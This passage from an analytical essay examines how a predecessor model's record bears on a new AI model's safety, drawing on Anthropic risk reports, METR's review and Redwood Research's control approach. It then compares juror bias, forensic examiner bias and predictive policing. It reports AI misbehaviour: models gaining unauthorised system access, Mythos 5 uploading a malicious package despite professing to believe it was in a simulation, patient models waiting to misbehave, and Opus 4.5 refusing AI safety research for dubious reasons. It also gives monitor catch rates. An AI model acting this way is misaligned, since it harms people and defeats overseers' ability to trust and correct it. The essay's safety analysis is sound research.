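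Anthropic also set out when its conclusions would stop applying to later models. A model would need further investigation if the company trained it on at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (attempts at practice tasks), or if its initial training produced gains equivalent to five times as much computing power. It would also need further investigation if its reasoning improved by about three months' worth of progress at the early-2025 rate.

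Opus 4.1 stayed within the limits and passed a lighter set of tests, so Anthropic considered it covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were not covered. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models more often recognised that they were being tested, which made their good behaviour in tests less informative.

METR, which reviewed the pilot, agreed that the risk was low. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do some simple misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely partly because of experience with previous models, so its outside review was not fully independent of the record it was checking.

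### Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's reply

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, makes four main claims. The first is that any model the company trains by its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous and consistent misaligned goals. Anthropic first supports this claim with experience from earlier models, arguing that if Opus 4.5 or an earlier model had been pursuing such goals, somebody would probably have seen warning signs by then. Anthropic's broader *Risk Report*, from the same month, also has a section on experience with prior models.

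Anthropic called this "not a fully general form of argument" and said that it depends on three conditions:

- The company has experience of deploying a model with similar training.
- That model is not dramatically less capable than the new one.
- It has shown no significant early warning signs, although many people could see how it behaved and researchers were actively looking for trouble.

Even if all three hold, someone could have tampered with the new model's training data. A misaligned model might also wait months after its release before acting, to avoid getting caught. A clean record is then equally probable whether the model is safe or waiting, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Anthropic argues that models would not learn to wait this long without earlier, less skilled models first failing where people could see them. That is plausible if abilities grow gradually, but a sudden jump in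 ability could skip the stage of visible failures.

The fivefold limits on scale, which Anthropic kept from the pilot, are meant to exclude such jumps. Each limit compares a new model with the last deployed model that the report covers, so three steps just under the limit could multiply to almost a 125-fold increase. The basic bound also weakens with each step. If an assessor is 95% sure that the first model is safe and 95% sure that each of three successors is no worse than the one before, the bound guarantees only 80% confidence that the last is safe. Fresh evidence about each model prevents this decline, and Anthropic required new tests of nearly every model it trained further.

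Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.5 in some respects. It was more over-eager when it operated a computer through the screen, and it took security-sensitive actions a little more often, such as using passwords in ways the user had not intended. It was also significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention when told to do so. Anthropic's argument was about consistent hidden goals, and none of these findings shows that Opus 4.6 had them. But the similarity between the models is better evidence that the new one lacks such goals than that it is as safe overall.

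Anthropic also used Opus 4.5 to help grade the tests of Opus 4.6 and to watch for suspicious actions in its employees' coding work. It trusted Opus 4.5 for this mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing its output, but also because it had behaved as expected in ordinary use. Opus 4.5's good record therefore supported both the expectation that Opus 4.6 would be safe and some of the tests of Opus 4.6. A hidden fault in Opus 4.5 would make both less reliable, so an assessor who treated them as independent would be too confident.

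METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disputes how similar Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were. METR had seen the unredacted report, received private information about the changes in scale and training, and run its own tests. It concluded that the changes were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR classed this as a minor issue, meaning one very unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion. It accepted Anthropic's first claim, which also rested on the incentives in training and on how hard it is to produce a subtly misaligned model through small changes.

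METR also agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks provided evidence about Opus 4.6 itself, which seems to have given METR some confidence that the predecessor's record could not. But METR was reviewing a version of the report from 3 March, about a month after the model's release. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model.

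Outsiders cannot easily judge how similar the two models are, because Anthropic redacted some details of their differences to protect its intellectual property. METR thought the redactions were reasonable, but they leave the public in much the same position as Judge Bloom when she excluded 229 crashes in *Benavides v. Tesla*, since readers cannot tell whether the earlier cases resemble the present one.

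### Mythos Preview and the August report

The condition about capability was harder to meet with Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was a larger step beyond Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been beyond their predecessors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) therefore gave the argument from earlier models "less overall weight". Anthropic still thought the argument gave some evidence, because the parts of the development process that matter most for alignment were similar enough. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called the argument weak and noted that Anthropic had admitted this.

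Anthropic was right to give the record less weight when the gap was larger, although it did not say how much less. It replaced the numerical limits on scale with a statement that it would probably repeat its analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change the result. This is safer than automatically extending an old conclusion, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed limit to check.

A new model can behave better than its predecessor and still be less safe, because risk also depends on what a model can do when it misbehaves. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also rated its risk higher than that of any earlier model. If a new model attempts something harmful half as often as its predecessor but is three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by half.

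The argument also holds only if a misaligned model would have revealed its goals. Anthropic said in April that its models up to Opus 4.6 lacked the ability to hide misaligned goals reliably. If later models become better at hiding them, equally clean records will be weaker evidence of safety.

Anthropic's next major assessment, in August 2026, covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2, and used a similar argument. The company said that earlier, less capable models had similar training and that it had not observed severe and pervasive misalignment in them, which it expected it would have noticed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the assessment covers events only up to 15 July, which he considers a long gap given how fast the field is moving.

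Model 2 was close to earlier models in overall ability. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. But Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. This difference may matter more than the overall difference to someone worried about sabotage of research.

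Models are also becoming harder to compare. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. If those tests have reached their limit, nobody can use them to show that a predecessor is "not dramatically less capable".

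According to Axios, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The record of earlier models was no longer clean enough to support the argument that a new one is safe.

### An incident found eight months late

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that the company had disclosed on 30 July. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during a test of its hacking abilities. The models were intentionally run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers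 had given the model internet access on purpose.

In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company's first scan of its records had missed it.

Knowing about this incident in February would probably not have reversed the conclusion about Opus 4.6. The argument from earlier models relied on the behaviour of Opus 4.5 and its predecessors, so an incident with Opus 4.6 itself left no gap in that record. Breaking into a computer during a hacking test also does not show that a model has consistent hidden goals. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 could be over-eager, and the incident may have been a more serious example of this. But the incident would have been direct evidence about the model under assessment, and knowing about it might have led the company to check its other test environments months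 earlier.

The incident does more to weaken the assumption that somebody would notice warning signs. Suppose that before looking at a model's record, we think there is a 10% chance it is seriously misaligned. If misalignment would show up in the record 95% of the time, a clean record reduces that chance to about 0.6%. If it would show up only 70% of the time, the chance is still about 3%. We can't tell from one missed incident which detection rate is closer to the truth, but it does show that a record can look clean because nobody has searched the right logs yet.

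Anthropic can reply that a model with consistent misaligned goals would leave many signs. If there were ten signs and each had an even chance of being noticed, the chance of missing all ten would be less than 1 in 1,000. This is a good reply as long as investigators miss each sign independently. But if they miss them for a shared reason, such as a scan that leaves out one company's test environment, they may be little more likely to notice any of ten signs than to notice a single one.

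The missing incident matters more to the April assessment, because by then Opus 4.6 was the predecessor. Anthropic cited the lack of worrying observations after it released its past models as evidence about Mythos Preview. That claim could still have been accurate, because the January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. But the assessment would have given readers an incomplete account of how Opus 4.6 behaved.

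Testing of earlier models had also left gaps. After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic discovered that in long conversations the model could become too encouraging towards simulated users with serious delusions. An earlier, smaller investigation had not shown this clearly. With Opus 4.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic's own tests had missed this, although the company learned of it before release. Neither behaviour was close to sabotage, but both show that a developer's own tests are not a complete record of how its models behave.

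An incident in a model's record can also be misread. In an analysis of the July incidents, Anthropic says it was most concerned about Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but the environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. Someone who took its stated belief at face value would have recorded the incident as a misunderstanding, but the follow-up experiment suggests that the model was willing to risk real harm.

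### When the record counts against a new model

Anthropic (2026) had rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "very low". (The summary originally gave the rating as "low", which the company corrected in June.) On 1 September, the company released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one new model with different levels of safeguards. It raised the risk rating because of the incidents, even though they had involved other models.

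This is consistent with how Anthropic had used its record before. If the good behaviour of earlier models is evidence that the company's training produces safe ones, their bad behaviour must be evidence against it. A developer that counted only the good behaviour could justify any release. Like the planner's railway, Fable 5.1 has no recognised right to be rated only on its own merits. If the higher rating is a mistake, Anthropic and its customers bear the consequences.

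The incidents are weaker evidence about Fable 5.1 if Anthropic changed whatever caused them. But the company would need to know the cause and show by testing that the change worked. The incidents also revealed mistakes in how people set up and monitored tests, which could affect any model, even one with entirely different training.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. These tests gave direct evidence about the model, so nobody needed to decide how closely it resembled its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Even a spotless record for the earlier model would have been a weak defence, because it could only have suggested that such a failure was unlikely, and the failure had already been observed.

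### Redwood Research's objection

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI models that might be misaligned, has long objected to relying on a model's apparent good intentions. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood made the case in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), before Anthropic had published any of these reports. They argue that it is hard to show that a capable model is not *scheming*, meaning secretly working against its developers, so developers should make sure that their safeguards would prevent a disaster even if it were. Redwood calls this *control*, and a company can test it by having a team try to defeat the safeguards with the model's help.

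This approach uses a predecessor's record only as evidence of what the new model might be able to do, not as evidence that the new model will behave well. This avoids the problem of the patient model, which would pass every test of its intentions by waiting to misbehave but would still have to get past the safeguards.

Anthropic's reports already partly reflect this view. The company assesses separately whether its monitoring and security would stop a harmful attempt, and does not claim that good behaviour by earlier models is enough. In February 2026, however, those safeguards were not strong enough to support the safety case on their own. For more than 90% of employees, an AI monitor started a check on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude made in its main coding tool. The monitor caught 91% of the attacks in one set of 187 simulated cases. It also raised about 10,000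 alarms a week, most of which other models filtered or summarised, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts.

The best reply to Redwood is that a company can use both kinds of evidence. If there is a 5% chance that a model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would get past the safeguards, the combined risk is 0.5%. Ignoring the 5% means treating the risk as 10%, which is deliberately pessimistic. Redwood's approach is safer when nobody can justify the 5% estimate, which becomes more likely as models learn to recognise tests. Control also often depends on a predecessor. A common method uses an older, weaker model to monitor the new one, because people are more confident that the older model cannot scheme.

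### Same actor, relative or product

How useful a predecessor's record is depends on what the two models share. Of the models in these reports, Opus 4.1 comes closest to being the same model as its predecessor, Opus 4. Anthropic built it in a way that should have left most of Opus 4's behaviour unchanged, and limited testing found no major new concerns. It was therefore reasonable to treat observations of Opus 4 as applying almost as well to Opus 4.1.

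The comparison with a person is still imperfect. Someone with two burglary convictions will probably have much the same character next month, but Anthropic warns that a small amount of further training can change a model's alignment significantly. The company exempts a new version from fresh testing only if the extra training used less than 5% of the computing power of the earlier fine-tuning and there is good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour.

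Developers may train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote, and Anthropic says that this often passes on the older model's tendencies. The older model's record is therefore informative about the new one, but faults can also persist through several generations. If an older model had secretly placed harmful examples in the training data, the new model could be dangerous because of the same predecessor whose record made it look safe. Anthropic thought this unlikely for Mythos Preview but could not rule it out by checking the data.

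If a company trains a new model largely from scratch, the record of its earlier models is mostly evidence about the company's methods, so the right thing to count is models rather than conversations. Suppose a company has released ten models, each used a hundred million times, and none has been seriously misaligned. Those billion uses are strong evidence about the ten models but much weaker evidence about an eleventh, because the company's methods have been tested only ten times. Even if the ten models were independent cases and any serious misalignment would have been noticed, the record would be consistent, at the 95% level, with the methods producing a seriously misaligned model as often as 26% of the time.

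Companies can do better than this by finding out why the earlier models behaved as they did. If researchers can show that a particular training method prevents a kind of misconduct, and the new model had the same training, the older models' good behaviour is more relevant than it would seem from a count alone. Likewise, if an investigation found that the July incidents happened because training had rewarded models for finishing tasks whatever stood in their way, any model with that training would be suspect, even if it had a new name and much greater abilities.

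However, a bad record is stronger evidence about a new model than a good record is. One shared fault can make the new model dangerous, so a serious failure in its predecessor is a strong reason to look for the same failure again. A clean record covers only what the two models have in common, and a new training method or ability can introduce a fault the predecessor never had. Engineers who are 80% sure that a replacement is no worse should therefore focus most of their testing on what has changed.

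## How a record prejudges a case, and how to prevent it

Most research on how a record cuts an inquiry short or biases how people read the evidence comes from courts, forensic laboratories and police departments. Researchers there can sometimes compare what people decide with and without the record.

### Jurors who learn of earlier convictions

American defendants who testify risk revealing their criminal records. According to *Reforming Prior Conviction Impeachment* (2023), a report from the defence lawyers' association NACDL, courts in all but three states routinely admit earlier convictions to attack the credibility of witnesses, including defendants. Jurors may use a conviction to decide whether to believe the defendant, but Rule 404(b) still forbids them to infer that his past crimes make him more likely to have committed this one.

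Experiments suggest that many jurors draw that inference anyway. In 1985 the psychologists Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks gave 160 people an account of a murder or car theft trial. When the defendant had no earlier conviction, 42.5% voted guilty, compared with 52.5% when he had been convicted of a different kind of crime and 75% when he had been convicted of the same crime. A perjury conviction should damage a witness's credibility the most, but in the murder trial 50% voted guilty when the defendant had a perjury conviction and 70% when he had a murder conviction. Only 20 people read each version, so these figures are rough.

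Bellin (2018) ran a larger experiment, with 393 usable answers, about a man accused of breaking into a store and stealing jewellery:

| What the mock jurors read | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| He testified, and they heard of no conviction | 62% |
| He testified, and they heard of a fraud conviction | 73% |
| He did not testify, and they heard of no conviction | 76% |
| He testified, and they heard of a robbery conviction | 82% |

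Of the jurors who heard of either conviction, 78% voted guilty, and the difference between that and 62% is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between robbery and fraud is less certain, because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in eight, but it is in the same direction as in the earlier experiment.

Hiding part of a record can introduce a different bias. In *Old Chief*, the Supreme Court let the jury know that the defendant was a felon but not what he had done. In *Evidence Law's Blind Spots*, Macleod (2023) tested this approach in experiments with 1,131 people, who read about either a black or a white defendant. Participants who heard of no conviction rated the two defendants equally likely to be guilty. When they learned only that the defendant had a conviction, they rated the black defendant more likely to be guilty. The difference disappeared once they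 learned that the earlier crime was violent, because this raised their estimates more for the white defendant, apparently because they had already assumed that the black defendant's crime was serious.

The main evidence from real trials is Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans's 2009 analysis of a survey of jurors, judges and lawyers in more than 300 felony cases in four American cities. When a defendant had a criminal record, the jury learned of it in about half of the cases where he testified, but in only 9% of those where he did not. Knowing about the record made no measurable difference to how believable jurors found him, but in marginal cases it could significantly increase the odds of a guilty verdict (Colb 2009, *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense*).

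Jurors may therefore be accepting weaker proof against people with records, which was one of the Supreme Court's worries in *Old Chief*. Colb argues in *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009) that such a jury is judging whether someone is suitable for preventive detention, when its job is to decide whether he committed a particular crime.

### Whether the harm is overstated

Laudan and Allen (2011), in *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths*, use the same trials to argue that revealing a record makes little difference. Juries convicted defendants with records at almost the same rate whether or not they knew about them:

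| Defendants with records | Jury knew | Jury did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Testified | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| Stayed silent | 72.7% | 71.4% |

Yet juries convicted about 76% of all defendants with records and 56% of those without. Laudan and Allen suggest that jurors may guess that a defendant has a record when he doesn't testify and calls no character witnesses. Or police and prosecutors may bring stronger cases against people with records. Laudan and Allen also object that most experiments use evenly balanced cases, in which almost any further evidence could change the verdict. A rise in convictions in these experiments therefore doesn't show that jurors gave the record too much weight.

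They are right about that, because an earlier burglary can be real evidence of a new one. But the trial data can't show that revealing a record is harmless. The 72.7% figure seems to come from 11 defendants, and the figures for those who testified match 42 convictions out of 54 and 36 out of 47. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a 15-point fall in the conviction rate to an 18-point rise, a range that includes the 16-point difference in Bellin's experiment.

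Bellin thinks the rates are similar because staying silent hurts a defendant about as much as a record does. Among defendants with no record, juries convicted 41% of those who testified and 70% of those who did not. Guilty defendants may have more reason to stay silent, which could explain some of the gap, but judges and jurors rated the evidence as about equally strong whether or not the defendant testified. If jurors are guessing at hidden records, they must sometimes wrongly suspect people who have none.

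### Examiners who know the expected answer

Experts are also open to suggestion. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that he or she had judged to be a match about five years earlier. The examiners were told that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly declared a match. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still saw a match.

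This study was tiny, and its hint was unusually strong. In a second study, six examiners made 48 decisions about prints they had judged before, some with milder hints such as news of a confession. Six decisions changed, two of them without any hint, so part of the problem is that examiners are inconsistent.

When a computer searches a fingerprint database, the true match is usually at or near the top of its ranked list, and examiners learn to expect it there. Dror and colleagues later tested the effect of this expectation. They moved the true matches around in lists that 23 examiners received as ordinary casework, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The examiners missed more matches low in the list and made more false matches near the top. A high rank is real evidence, but a court that hears about the computer's ranking and then the examiner's opinion may count that evidence twice, because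 the ranking can influence the opinion.

In 2011 Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian gave 17 DNA analysts the data from an American rape case without telling them about the case. The original analysts knew that another man had implicated the suspect, and had concluded that the suspect's DNA could be in the sample. Of the 17, only one agreed, twelve excluded the suspect, and four called the data inconclusive. Laboratories interpret mixed samples by different rules, so knowledge of the testimony may not explain the whole difference.

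### Records that produce themselves

A record can also influence which new cases enter it. Some police departments have used programs that predict where crime will happen based on where officers have recorded it, but officers record more crime where they patrol more. In 2016 the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac applied the published method behind one program, PredPol, to drug arrests in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that people used drugs at similar rates across the city, but police had made most of their arrests in a few poor, mostly non-white areas. The program would have sent officers back to those areas. When Lum and Isaac added recorded crimes in the places it targeted, it predicted a higher likelihood of crime there.

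Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. The police have 100 patrols a month, and each patrol records half a crime on average in either district. They could divide the patrols in proportion to the record so far, or send 80 of them to the district with more recorded crime.

| Month | Record if patrols are proportional | First district's share | Record if 80 patrols go to the leader | First district's share |
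|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 90 and 60 | 60% | 100 and 50 | 67% |
| 5 | 210 and 140 | 60% | 260 and 90 | 74% |
| 10 | 360 and 240 | 60% | 460 and 140 | 77% |

With proportional patrols, the original error never shrinks, and it becomes more convincing. A gap of 360 to 240 looks far too large to be chance, even though the districts are identical. If most patrols go to the district with the higher count, the error also grows.

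In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved that under proportional patrols, a district with even slightly more crime than the other will eventually receive almost all the patrols, though this can take a very long time. If both districts start with 50 recorded crimes and one has twice as much crime as the other, the higher-crime district should account for 90% of the record after about 4,500 crimes, although its correct share is 67%. If it has only 10% more crime, reaching even 75% would take about 12 million crimes. The researchers' remedy is to give less weight to crimes from heavily patrolled places. In the table's first month, dividing new crimes by patrols gives 30/60 and 20/40, which are equal, so the districts have the same amount of crime.

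Later evidence about real programs is mixed. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018 by researchers who included founders of PredPol, the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers used the program's predictions and days when they used a human analyst's. This suggests that the program was no worse than the analysts, who might have had the same bias. PredPol's makers also said that they relied on crimes reported by victims and did not use drug arrests. Reports depend less on patrols, but simulations based on Bogotá (Akpinar and colleagues, 2021) showed that a program can still send officers to the wrong places if victims in some districts report fewer crimes. Accuracy has also been a problem. In 2023 reporters at The Markup checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported.

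### When the statistics are sound

Better evidence could in principle correct all of these errors, but some philosophers think that judging a person by a group can be wrong even without any error. Rima Basu discusses a waiter who knows that black diners tip less on average and concludes that a particular black diner will tip badly. Basu argues that even if the waiter is right and serves the man politely, the belief wrongs the diner, because we owe it to people not to treat them as mere instances of a group.

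Bolinger, who devised the example of the rodeo and the boy scouts, distinguishes estimating a probability from *accepting* a conclusion, which means reasoning and acting as if it were true. The woman who handed John Hope Franklin her coat check had accepted that he was an attendant. One such mistake is a small insult, but the same people suffer it repeatedly, and the mistakes together reinforce the expectation that black people will be in low-status jobs. Bolinger concludes that accepting a racial generalisation about someone requires stronger evidence than its probability alone would suggest.

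Gardiner replies that the evidence doesn't support most of these beliefs, so condemning them requires no special moral rule. The woman at the club overlooked that Franklin wasn't wearing a uniform. Even with no other evidence, a high rate would have supported only the belief that he was *probably* an attendant. If the evidence does support a belief, Gardiner would look for the moral fault elsewhere, such as in how the person acts on it.

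This reply covers most real cases, but perhaps not all. Chang and colleagues accept that the woman's inference might have been statistically reasonable if race had been the only distinguishing feature. Even then, Basu and Bolinger could object to what she did. Bolinger's objection seems easier to defend than Basu's, because it allows people to hold accurate estimates and limits only what they do with them.

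Gardiner's complaint about overlooked evidence applies to an AI model as much as to a person, as do the problems of double counting, expected answers and records that reflect where people looked. For example, a laboratory that closely monitors only its most troublesome model will find most of its incidents there. But the objections of Basu and Bolinger, like the argument from autonomy, depend on what we owe to persons. No one has established that a laboratory wrongs a new model by demanding less proof of danger after a run of incidents, whereas a jury that did the same to a defendant would be unjust.

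### Safeguards, in the order of use

1. Fix the reference class and the weight of the record before examining the case, so that neither drifts towards the expected answer. An investigator might write down prior odds of 9 to 1, with the data behind them. The cost is that the figure will be wrong if an unforeseen feature turns out to matter, so the investigator should be able to revise it openly.

2. Write down what evidence about the case would reverse the result. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 and the decision requires at least 4 to 1, any evidence more than 2.25 times as probable if the claim is false will reverse it. This takes time, and a list can leave out the evidence that matters most. A company that sees an assessor's list can also prepare its product to pass.

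3. Examine the case before looking at the record. In 2008 Dan Krane and other DNA experts proposed *sequential unmasking*, in which an analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. In a later version by Dror and colleagues, analysts may revise their first conclusion but must document the change. Somebody else has to control what the analyst sees and when, which is hard for a small laboratory. Some examinations also need background information. A pathologist may be unable to interpret an injury without knowing where the body was found.

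4. Use examiners who don't know the expected answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to have a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams, none of whom knew the aim, to investigate the model. Three teams found it within the three days allowed. Those teams could inspect the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. Auditors should therefore be blind to the expected answer but not to the evidence. Blind audits use a lot of skilled labour, and the teams in this one had reason to suspect a fault because they knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise. To find out how often auditors raise false alarms, researchers would also have to give them ordinary models.

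5. Review cases that the record cleared as well as those it flagged. In the earlier customs example, officers who stopped only the passengers fitting the profile would miss ten smugglers among the other 9,500. If officers never search those passengers, their records will show that every smuggler they catch fits the profile. But they would have to search about 950 of them at random to expect to find one smuggler, at a cost in staff time and in intrusion on about 949 innocent people.

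### A test for prejudgment

Someone can check whether a record has prejudged a case by considering what findings anyone could realistically obtain about the case and how each would affect the result. If no such finding could change the result, the record has prejudged the case, unless it is strong enough to justify ending the inquiry. Ending the inquiry makes sense when the burden of continuing would outweigh the harm that continuing could be expected to prevent, as long as nobody has a right to the inquiry.

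Suppose detectives think a man with two burglary convictions is 90% likely to have burgled the house next door, and will charge him if the probability is at least 80%. There is a fresh fingerprint on the window. The chance that it belongs to somebody else is 5% if he is guilty and 60% if he is innocent. If it does belong to somebody else, the probability that he is guilty falls to 43%, and the detectives should not charge him. Comparing the fingerprint with his is cheap and could change their decision. If they don't compare them, or have already decided to dismiss a mismatch, they have prejudged him by his record.

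A ministry may be right to rely on the record without investigating further. Suppose a new railway is expected to cost £100 million and bring benefits worth £400 million, and none of forty similar railways cost more than four times its estimate. At the 95% confidence level, the chance of such an overrun is at most about 7%. If an overrun that large would leave the public £50 million worse off, a ground survey that was certain to predict it would save at most about £3.5 million on average (7% of £50 million). If the survey costs £5 million, the ministry can approve the line without it. The ministry might still need the survey to set the budget, because much smaller overruns matter for that decision.

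Suppose a laboratory estimates from its earlier models that a new one has a 4% chance of being seriously misaligned, and will release it if the chance is below 10%. An audit would catch 75% of misaligned models and raise a false alarm about 10% of sound ones. An alarm would raise the chance to 24% and stop the release, so skipping the audit would prejudge the model. If the false-alarm rate were 50%, an alarm would raise the chance to only about 6%, and the laboratory would release the model whatever the auditors found. The laboratory would then be prejudging the model by the record of earlier ones, because a 4% chance of serious harm is too high to justify ending the investigation. It would need a better audit, or safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned.
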